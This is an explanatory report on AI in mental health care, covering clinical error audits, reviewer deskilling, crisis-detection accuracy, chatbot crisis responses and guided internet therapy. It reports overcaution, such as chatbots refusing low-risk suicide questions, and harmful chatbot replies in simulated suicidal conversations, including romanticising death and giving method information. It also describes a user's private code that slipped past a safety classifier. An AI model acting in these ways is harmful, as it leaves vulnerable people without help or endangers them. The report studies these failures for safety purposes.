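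Among the Chinese admissions for which the AI reached an acceptable diagnosis, 55% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76% for the American admissions and 40% for the teaching cases, but the researchers tested these two groups only on smaller models they could host themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the audit, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of the Chinese admissions, but 35% of those successes included a potentially harmful decision.

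These figures don't measure injuries, because the AI wasn't used to treat patients. Clinicians also disagree about what counts as harmful. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors, their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

The most common failure was leaving out something urgent, such as a drug to prevent blood clots on the first day. This is probably harder for a reviewer to spot than a wrong dose, because the error doesn't appear on the page. The share of potentially harmful decisions rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last decision before discharge.

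The audit then tested what happens after someone finds an error. At the first error in a case, the researchers either told the AI that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider, or gave it a correction that named the problem, the right action and the reason. Clinicians rated 150 such errors.

| What happened next | After a bare rejection | After a correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
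| The AI fixed the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| It fixed the error and its next decision was defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem appeared within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A reject button alone is therefore weak oversight. Corrections had the same effect in a structured form as in ordinary prose, so the clinical content mattered, not the format. Writing that content takes longer than pressing a button, and a clinic has to allow for the time in its staffing.

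The increase in new problems is harder to explain, because few of the corrections were themselves risky. Chen and colleagues suspect that the AI sometimes kept following a correction after the patient's condition had changed. Suppose Denise has a cold, and her therapist tells the software to ignore a bad week in her sleep diary and keep her sleep schedule the same. That is good advice for a week, but the software might still be following it a month later. A therapist who corrects the software should also check the next schedule or two.

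The researchers found the errors first, so the audit doesn't measure whether clinicians would have noticed them. Its correction results are closer to a best case for human review.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A clinician who mostly approves an AI's work gets less practice doing that work and may become worse at judging it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

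*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software.

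The drop is large, but the study was observational, and the patients differed somewhat between the two periods. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier rather than less skilled. Detection of cancers and advanced adenomas didn't fall.

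*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested for a loss of skill and found none. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

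| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly between the beginning and the end. The result for the experienced group does not rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, and several of the inexperienced endoscopists did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

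The Norwegian study's design is better suited to the question, so the evidence for rapid skill loss is weaker than the Polish study's headline result suggests. But endoscopists in both studies still did the examinations themselves. A therapist who spent years approving drafts would no longer talk with clients, which is a bigger change than having software point out polyps. A clinic can reduce the risk of skill loss by having reviewers keep some clients of their own.

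### Ways to make review work better

Having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's might help them catch its mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. The dermatology physicians all answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when the assistant was wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped whether its opinion came before or after the clinician's. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which computer suggestions helped little once physicians had formed a hypothesis. Judging first may therefore protect against some bad advice but lead clinicians to ignore some good advice. It also takes nearly as long as doing the task without AI, so it suits a first diagnosis better than working through dozens of messages in an evening.

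Reviewers can also be warned about which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training judged six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This is a useful gain from an inexpensive addition, though the true effect could be from about 1 to 14 points. The rating models may also be better at spotting planted errors than errors they would have made themselves, and a green light on a wrong answer could make reviewers less careful.

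Planted errors can also be a remedy. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and tell the screener afterwards. A therapy service could do the same with drafts, as long as the system blocks every planted error before a client sees it. Reviewers would then see errors more often, and the service would have its own estimate of how many they catch. A reviewer who found 30 of 50 planted errors would have a catch rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The clinical trials used planted errors to measure physicians, which is good evidence that the method can reveal weak review, but they didn't test whether regular exposure makes reviewers better.

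Limits on workload are easy to justify when doctors can sign insurance refusals in 1.2 seconds each, but experiments give less guidance on where to set them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. The advice corrected a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice larger but left their rate unchanged, whereas one would expect hurried experts to defer more often if deference came from divided attention. Mackworth's volunteers did better when they alternated half-hour spells of watching with half-hour rests, which is a reason to limit the length of a reviewing session as well as the number of cases in it.

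The remaining option is to give reviewers fewer cases, chosen so that a larger share contain errors. The Swedish breast-screening trial, which used a second radiologist only for the riskiest scans, supports this. But a flag is also advice from the AI, and the inexperienced readers who saw false aneurysm alarms often believed them, while the very experienced readers didn't. A clinic that uses flags to choose cases for human review should give those cases to its most experienced staff and mix in some unflagged ones, so that reviewers can't assume every case has something wrong with it.

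## Can software tell when a patient needs a person?

Giving reviewers fewer, riskier cases works only if the software picks the right ones. In therapy, it has to pick them from words alone, often within seconds, when a patient may be about to hurt themselves.

### How detection works

The simplest detector raises an alert when a message contains a listed word or phrase, such as "suicide" or "kill myself". It costs little to run and works instantly, and anyone can see why it raised an alert. But it would miss Denise's message at two in the morning that she would rather not wake up, which contains none of the listed words. It would also raise an alert about a client who mentions that a cousin died by suicide ten years ago.

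A classifier learns from examples instead. Developers collect messages that people have labelled dangerous or safe. The program turns each message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It scores a new message by how closely the message resembles the dangerous examples, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. It could match Denise's message to "I want to die", although the two share hardly any words.

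The third method is to have a second language model read the whole conversation and judge whether the person is at risk. This is slower and more expensive, and the model may give different answers for the same conversation, but it can use context. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the mental health chatbot Ash who explained a private code. Shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's classifier didn't flag the messages, though anyone who had read the earlier explanation would have understood them.

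### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service has 100,000 conversations, and in 200 of them the person is in real danger. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 180 of the 200 and misses 20. Its specificity is 99%, so it wrongly flags 998 of the other 99,800. Only 180 of the 1,178 alerts, or about 15%, are correct.

This is the base-rate problem. When danger is rare, even a small error rate among people who are safe produces more false alerts than true ones. The table varies the figures one or two at a time.

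| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 180 | 20 | 998 | 15% |
| Sensitivity rises to 99% | 198 | 2 | 998 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 99.9% | 180 | 20 | 100 | 64% |
| Specificity falls to 95% | 180 | 20 | 4,990 | 3% |
| 1,000 people in danger instead of 200 | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| 20 people in danger instead of 200 | 18 | 2 | 1,000 | 2% |
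| Stricter threshold: sensitivity 70%, specificity 99.9% | 140 | 60 | 100 | 58% |

Better sensitivity finds more of the patients who need a person but hardly changes the chance that an alert is correct, while better specificity raises that chance a great deal. The last row is closer to the choice a designer usually faces, because raising the threshold on an existing detector reduces false alarms but also misses more people, three times as many in this example.

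A 15% hit rate is useful because a clinician would have to read only six or seven flagged conversations to find one person in danger, compared with about 500 random ones. A service with 35,000 conversations a month would get about 14 alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 34 hours of clinicians' time a month, which the service could easily manage.

A service can also check each alert before sending it to a person, for instance by having a language model reread the conversation or by asking the patient directly about suicide. If that check kept 95% of the real alerts and removed 80% of the false ones, 371 alerts would remain and 46% of them would be real, but the service would miss nine more people. The check would help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the system that raised the alert.

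### How accurate real detectors are

Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash's safeguards on 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. The chatbot itself should offer crisis resources when it detects a risk, and a separate classifier provides a second layer of protection. A language model assessed every conversation four times, and clinicians then read those that the model had flagged but the classifier had not.

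They confirmed suicide risk or self-harm in 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of them, which supports having more than one layer of safeguards. The classifier had caught another 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were real cases, it caught only 85% of the real cases in the group.

Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. They found six with real risk. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so 55% of its flags were right. That is far higher than 15%, partly because risk was five times as common on Ash as in the worked example. If only 200 conversations in 100,000 were dangerous, about 19% of the same judge's flags would be right.

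Six cases are too few to show that a detector catches everything. A detector that caught only 60% of real cases would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all six. Stamatis and colleagues put the upper limit on complete failures at 0.5% of conversations. Only 1% of conversations contained a real risk, so that limit alone would allow Ash to fail half the people who needed help. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash.

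Simulations can provide more emergencies for testing software. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a test in which language models played people with preset levels of suicide risk, some open about it and others guarded. Three clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations so that researchers could compare a language model's judgements with theirs. Researchers know a simulated patient's level of risk, which they rarely know for a real patient. But simulated patients may not signal danger in some of the ways real patients do, such as by using a colour code.

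### How chatbots reply to people in crisis

A system can recognise a crisis and still handle it badly. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, run between May and July. A language model played six suicidal characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, at two stages, before and after forming a suicide plan. Another language model, GPT-5.4, checked the chatbots' replies for harmful behaviour, such as romanticising death, discouraging contact with other people or giving information about methods.

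| Product | Recognised the risk | Showed five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) and Replika | 44–58% of conversations | 77–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10% |

Grok detected the risk nearly as often as Claude but gave harmful replies far more often. If companies reported only how often their chatbots detect a crisis, the two would look similar.

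Several products did worse as the danger grew. Character.AI's characters fully recognised the risk in 62–88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17–28% once the person had a plan. Grok's rate of serious harm rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23% to 10%.

Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour, but they didn't check how GPT-5.4 applied them to the conversations. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the models it judged. Errors or bias in GPT-5.4's judgments probably can't explain a gap as large as the one between the companion apps and the safest models, but they make the order of GPT-5.5 and Claude less reliable.

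Psychosis and mania are harder to detect than open talk of suicide because the patient may not think anything is wrong. Denise, delighted with her repainted kitchen, would be asking for praise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in difficult conversations about mental health problems, including psychosis and mania, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released two months earlier. OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the conversations, and a program did the scoring. Clinicians found 39% fewer bad replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, which is a smaller but perhaps more believable improvement.

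Long conversations are another difficulty. OpenAI built a test from long exchanges in which its models were especially likely to fail, and estimates that its latest models at the time stayed more than 95% reliable. It also says GPT-5's safety held up better over long conversations than that of earlier models, which means the earlier ones got worse as people kept talking. Liao and colleagues stopped at 20 turns, but some people talk to a companion app every night for months.

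### How chatbots judge urgency

In February 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues) found that OpenAI's consumer health service under-triaged emergencies in 52% of responses, advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone straight to hospital.

The figure comes from only four written cases of severe asthma or a dangerous complication of diabetes, each in 16 versions. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses.

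The format of the test also affects the measured failure rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of the four cases to six other models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time when they had to answer the original exam-style question with a letter, and 50% when they replied freely to a message written as a patient might write it. Every free-text error was advice to get care the same day, which was scored as "within 24–48 hours". Many answers also included advice to go to hospital if some further sign was present, as a telephone nurse might give. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the service would fail a real patient, though Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself.

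Another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings is harder to explain away because it concerns a banner that either appears or doesn't. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of the 988 crisis line, but did so for only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared for all 16 versions of his message that gave only his symptoms, but for none of the 16 that also mentioned normal blood tests, which have no bearing on whether he needed a crisis line. The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought about a method than for those who had.

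The broadest psychiatric test is more reassuring about missed emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 invented cases, including psychosis, mania and eating disorders. The chatbots rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), but in all 23 they still recommended care within 48 hours. Across all levels of urgency, 97% of their 786 errors were too cautious. They overstated the urgency of 80% of the cases that could have waited up to a week.

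These chatbots received every relevant fact in one message, which is easier than getting the facts from a frightened person. They also reported high confidence in nearly every answer, including their answers on all 23 emergencies they missed, so a rule to call a clinician when a chatbot reported low confidence would have caught none of those emergencies.

The excess caution may be partly fixable. The chatbots mostly ranked the cases sensibly but set the cutoffs between levels in the wrong places. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted each chatbot's cutoffs, accuracy improved and the number of missed emergencies did not rise, at least on new wordings of the same cases. Some of the apparent errors may not have been errors, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

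### Whether newer models do better

Much of the best-known research is about models that few people still use. The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* relies heavily on a study of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Liao and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only this summer, and OpenAI and Google have already released successors to both.

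Newer models are often safer, but not reliably. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer chatbots within the same model families. The share of emergencies they recognised rose by seven percentage points for Claude Sonnet and four for Grok, stayed the same for GPT-5 and fell by nearly four for Gemini Pro. Stamatis and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 12% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. They tested the models without the extra protections that a finished product may have, but a clinic that builds a service on one of these models should still repeat its safety tests after every update.

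Two small studies from other fields show how much the choice of model matters. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Large language models for late-life depression* applied a stricter standard, requiring a crisis response that left out nothing important. ChatGPT met it in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

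### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than a billion. If the shares haven't changed, about 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

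The company warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would add a million people to the count.

The same arithmetic shows why a general-purpose chatbot can't easily copy a therapy service. If OpenAI checked each user once a week with the detector from the worked example, it would get more than 11 million alerts a week. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 24,000 full-time staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

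### What happens after an alert

Even a perfect detector doesn't help if no one is there to respond to its alert. The table shows what happens to Denise's 2 a.m. message under four kinds of response.

| Response | What has to happen next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line number on the screen | Denise calls or texts 988, which answers at any hour | She may not do it |
| A message to her therapist | The therapist sees it and contacts her | The therapist is probably asleep |
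| A message to a friend or relative | That person sees it and knows what to do | They have no training, and may be asleep too |
| A live transfer | A person on duty joins the conversation | The service must pay for night staff, and Denise may not want to talk to a stranger |

Showing a crisis line number on the screen is the simplest and most common response, and it is all that the laws in New York and California require. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, went slightly further. Its founder, Alison Darcy, writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that when Woebot detected worrying language, it reminded users that nobody was reading in real time and directed them to human services. This reminder is honest and keeps users from waiting for someone to step in.

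A message to the therapist reaches the person who knows Denise best. This works well during working hours, but an alert like Grow Therapy's may go unread until morning if it is sent at night.

OpenAI has tried the third response. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name one person as a "trusted contact", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026). If automated systems and trained reviewers detect signs that the user may be in serious danger of self-harm, ChatGPT may notify the contact. The human review should spare families some false alarms, but it delays the notification. The feature is also optional, and setting it up may be hard for somebody already in crisis, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

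A similar system for alerting parents did badly in an outside test. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, reports that testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. The system sent two alerts across 450 test prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Some prompts may not have deserved an alert, but it's hard to justify sending none about explicit suicidal thoughts as sensible caution. A parent who has switched the alerts on may also assume that no alert means nothing is wrong.

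A live transfer doesn't depend on someone noticing a message in the morning or on Denise picking up a telephone. Limbic's telephone service for Medicare patients has something similar. Any such service still needs a plan for when nobody answers. If the person on duty responds within five minutes 80% of the time, and unanswered alerts then go to an equally reliable colleague, one of them will respond 96% of the time. A third step could be a crisis team. Denise should have the 988 number on her screen throughout.

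The studies above can't show which response saves more lives. Stamatis and colleagues counted a case as a success if Ash offered crisis resources, whether or not the user contacted anyone. Weilnhammer and colleagues didn't measure what happened to patients, and Liao and colleagues had no patients to follow. Darcy reports that Woebot recorded no serious adverse events among more than 1.5 million users. But the company found such events through user reports, surveys and transcript reviews, which might miss a user who died after closing the app.

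Until somebody runs a proper comparison, a service can at least count how many people are lost at each step. Of the 180 people whose danger the detector caught, 36 would speak to someone if one in five called the number on the screen. With live transfers, about 100 would if staff answered 80% of them in time and 70% of those patients stayed to talk. These shares are invented, but a service could measure all of them, and they may matter more than another few points of the detector's sensitivity.

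### What false alarms do to patients

A false alarm takes up five minutes of a clinician's time, but it can do more harm to the patient. Someone who mentions a dark thought and immediately gets a hotline number may feel that the conversation is over. If the system also alerts a parent or an employer's health service, the consequences may last for years.

Caution can also stop a chatbot from answering ordinary questions. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a RAND study in which Gemini wouldn't say how many people in the United States die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT wouldn't recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. The GPT-5 models later directly answered all the lowest-risk questions from that study, but Ash did so only 5% of the time. A person might ask a low-risk question to find out whether the subject is safe to raise.

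The most serious worry is that people will learn which words set off an alert and stop using them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts and later died by suicide. An alert to one of them might have saved her, but she might have told ChatGPT nothing if she had known it could send one.

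A service could easily overlook this kind of silence. Suppose 50 of the 200 people in danger start to hide it. The detector still catches 90% of those who speak openly, so it does as well in tests as before, but it now finds only 135 of the 200. The number of alerts falls, and managers may conclude that their patients are doing better.

In three conversations involving self-harm that Stamatis and colleagues counted as failures, Ash gave no crisis resources. In one, the user had received a hotline number a week earlier, and this time Ash talked through the urge to self-harm. The user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away. One grateful message doesn't prove that this was safe, but it suggests that the right response to a disclosure is sometimes a calm conversation, with a person ready to step in if it goes badly.

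A service can make patients less likely to hide how they feel by telling them at the start who may see what they write, what would lead to a call, and whom it would call. Denise and her therapist could choose that person while she is well. The software could also ask her a direct question before it alerts anyone, unless the danger is already plain. Some patients will still hide their feelings, as some do from their therapists, so a service shouldn't cancel the next appointment just because the software has sent no alerts.

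## Does human contact make psychological treatment work better?

Denise might still need her therapist even if software never missed a crisis, because seeing a person may be part of what makes her better. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, the psychologist Robert Levenson points to decades of research in which patients did better when they felt their therapist listened, understood and cared. They also did better when both were committed to working on the problem together, which researchers call the therapeutic or working alliance. If the alliance helps cause the improvement, a clinician can be worth having even without ever correcting an error.

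The rival view is that most of the benefit comes from the exercises. *Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* (2021) pooled 76 trials to estimate what each part of an online programme adds. Behavioural activation, in which patients plan activities that are rewarding or matter to them, seemed to lower the final PHQ-9 score by an extra 1.8 points on its 27-point scale. Relaxation seemed to raise it by 1.2 points. Whether Denise is told to plan a walk with her sister or to practise breathing may matter more than whether a person or a program tells her.

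It is hard to tell from research on the alliance between patients and therapists whether human contact improves treatment, because patients who are already recovering may think better of their therapists. A fairer test is to give all patients the same exercises but assign a person to only some of the patients.

### Guided and unguided internet therapy

Internet therapy makes it possible to test whether human contact improves treatment. Patients work through online lessons and exercises, usually from cognitive behavioural therapy. In a guided programme, a person, often a psychology student, follows their progress and sends comments. In an unguided programme, patients work alone, perhaps with automatic reminders.

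Much of the case for guidance rests on *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021), which analysed the individual records of 8,107 people from 36 trials. Guided patients finished treatment 0.8 points lower on the PHQ-9 than unguided patients, a small difference. Unguided patients still did better than people who received usual care. Guided and unguided patients did not clearly differ six and 12 months after the trials began, though only eight trials reported results at each point.

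Guidance mattered more for people who were more depressed. Those with mild symptoms (a score of 5 to 9) gained little or nothing from it. The table shows how many people in two groups with more severe symptoms saw those symptoms fall by at least half. The last column assumes 107 minutes of a psychologist's time per patient, the average that Bur, Bielinski and colleagues (2022) report in *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance*.

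| PHQ-9 score at the start | Guided | Unguided | People guided for each extra success | Psychologist's time for each extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10–14 (moderate) | 46% | 39% | About 14 | About 25 hours |
| 15–19 (moderately severe) | 55% | 40% | About 7 | About 12 hours |

Spending twelve hours to halve the symptoms of one additional person with serious depression seems reasonable. The figure is rough because the psychologists in Bur's trial worked with milder cases, and most of Karyotaki's trials compared one kind of programme with a control group rather than comparing the two kinds with each other.

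Newer analyses cover more trials and find a smaller average gap between guided and unguided treatment. *Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects in Internet- and Mobile-Based Interventions for Depression* (Terhorst, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) found almost no overall advantage for guidance, though guidance again helped more when symptoms were more severe. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* (Harrer, Miguel and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller gap among 22,144 people with diagnosed conditions.

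Trials that directly compare guided and unguided versions of a treatment give a different result. *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* pooled ten of them and found a modest benefit from guidance. Harrer and colleagues also describe two depression products that researchers tested with and without guidance.

| Evidence | Advantage of guidance, in standard deviations |
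|---|---|
| Terhorst and colleagues, 102 depression trials | 0.07, which could be chance |
| Harrer and colleagues, 168 trials across eight disorders | 0.05, which could be chance |
| Ten direct comparisons in eating disorders | 0.26 |
| Two depression products tested in both forms | 0.27 and 0.48 |

The direct comparisons deserve more weight because both groups had the same exercises and came from the same pool of patients. If one team's guided programme is compared with another team's unguided one, the patients and control groups may differ too. The term "unguided" can also be misleading, because many such programmes send reminders and everyone in Harrer's trials had a diagnostic interview. In depression, programmes without any reported encouragement, human or automatic, had an effect of 0.47, compared with 0.62 for all programmes.

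The need for human support also seems to depend on the problem being treated. Unguided insomnia programmes beat usual care by 0.90 standard deviations and guided ones by 0.83, so Denise could probably do her sleep therapy with little help once somebody had checked that it was safe for her. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the effect was 0.67 with guidance and only 0.19 without it, although the unguided figure comes from just three comparisons.

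The newest pooled analysis, published in 2026, covers 141 trials of internet therapy for depression and divides support into seven levels. Individual feedback, mostly from licensed therapists, did best on average. It beat simple human encouragement by 0.19 and technical help by 0.27, but it wasn't clearly better than automated feedback or no support at all. In the 45 most rigorous trials, the levels did about equally well, though automated support had the largest estimated effect. These results cast some doubt on the view that every course of treatment needs a therapist.

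### Keeping people in treatment

Patients have to do the exercises to benefit from them. In the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, guided patients completed an average of 76% of their sessions, compared with 54% for unguided patients. In *An individual participant data meta-analysis of predictors of adherence to internet-based interventions*, Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues found that people who completed more of a programme were less depressed afterwards, even allowing for how depressed they had been at the start. The cause could run the other way, since people who feel better may find it easier to carry on.

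Human support may help patients continue treatment even without clinical advice. *Adherence to Internet-Based Mobile-Supported Stress Management* pooled three trials of a stress programme. Participants completed 71% of it when someone commented on their exercises, 69% when someone only encouraged them to continue, and 42% when they had only administrative support. In Mohr, Duffecy and colleagues' *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating a Manualized TeleCoaching Protocol for Improving Adherence* (2013), telephone coaching led people with depression to log in on more days. Karyotaki and colleagues found no strong evidence that results depended on whether the guide was a lay person, a student or a licensed therapist. This finding weighs against a law that allows only licensed people to help, at least when the task is encouragement.

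Bur and colleagues looked for other reasons why guidance works. They gave 302 adults with mild to moderate symptoms the same eight-week programme and randomly varied four additions: weekly emails from a psychologist, a diagnostic interview, a module on motivation, and automated emails. Only the psychologist's emails improved results, and only slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations.

The researchers estimated that greater use of the programme and a better alliance after two weeks together accounted for 38.5% of this benefit, in nearly equal shares. Most of the benefit remained unexplained, and this kind of analysis can't prove what caused the explained part.

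By then the psychologists had sent each patient only about two emails, but guided patients already reported a much stronger bond with the people treating them. That bond had no clear link with recovery. Patients improved more when they agreed with the programme's tasks and goals, which an unguided programme can also encourage. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect of the bond. A few emails also offer much less of a relationship than Denise has with a therapist she has met thirty times.

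Guidance from a therapist doesn't always lead patients to do more homework. In *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy*, a 2026 trial in patients with persistent physical symptoms, therapists sent each guided patient about 16 messages. Guided patients handed in an average of 7.5 homework assignments and unguided patients 6.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

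### Trials of chatbots built on language models

A chatbot can answer Denise at any hour and adapt an exercise to what she has just said. It might replace some of what a guide does, so results from older online programmes may not apply to it.

The best-known trial is still that of Dartmouth's Therabot. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, 106 of them got Therabot and 104 went on a waiting list. The software prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

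Depression scores fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, and anxiety scores fell by an average of 31% among those with anxiety. Some of that improvement would have happened without the chatbot. Users also rated their trust in Therabot and their communication with it as comparable to that with a professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

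Jacobson monitored all the messages in the Therabot trial himself, with the participants' consent, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. The trial therefore didn't test a chatbot working alone. Monitoring may have made the treatment safer. It may also have made it work better, because people may take the exercises more seriously when they know a researcher is reading. Bur and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own trial, that patients benefited partly from knowing a person would support them. Nobody can separate the chatbot's effect from the monitoring's in the Therabot results, because the waiting-list group had neither.

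The eating disorder results also come only from people who were at risk but had no established disorder, according to *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a 2026 review. The review calls for larger trials that compare chatbots with other treatments.

Some later studies have used better comparisons, but they mostly vary the software. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments only. This design can show whether a purpose-built product is worth having. The Woebot trial in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared generative and rules-based versions among 160 people, but it lasted only two weeks and had no follow-up. Neither trial compared users who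 had a therapist with users who did not.

Other studies test software combined with human care. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied a Limbic tool that NHS patients used alongside group therapy. They report better outcomes and engagement, but patients were not randomised, so those who used the tool may have been more motivated to begin with. Limbic staff also took part in the research. *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (2025) reports that a programme combining AI with human support was about as effective as human care. This is encouraging for services that want to use less therapist time, but only a comparison with the same AI alone would show what the human support added.

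A direct test would give every patient the same chatbot and randomly assign them to no additional human contact, a weekly message from a coach, or a weekly call from a therapist. If human contact added 0.26 standard deviations, as in the eating disorder trials, researchers would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The three groups would need about 700 people in total, more than three times as many as the Therabot trial, plus extra to allow for dropouts. Staff would also have to handle emergencies the same way in every group, or the chatbot-only group would have hidden human support.

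### Dependence and disclosure

Denise may come to rely on a chatbot that is always available, and write to it every evening instead of calling her sister. Her mood could improve for a month while she loses touch with the people who would help her in a relapse. The PHQ-9 wouldn't show this loss of contact because it has no question about friends.

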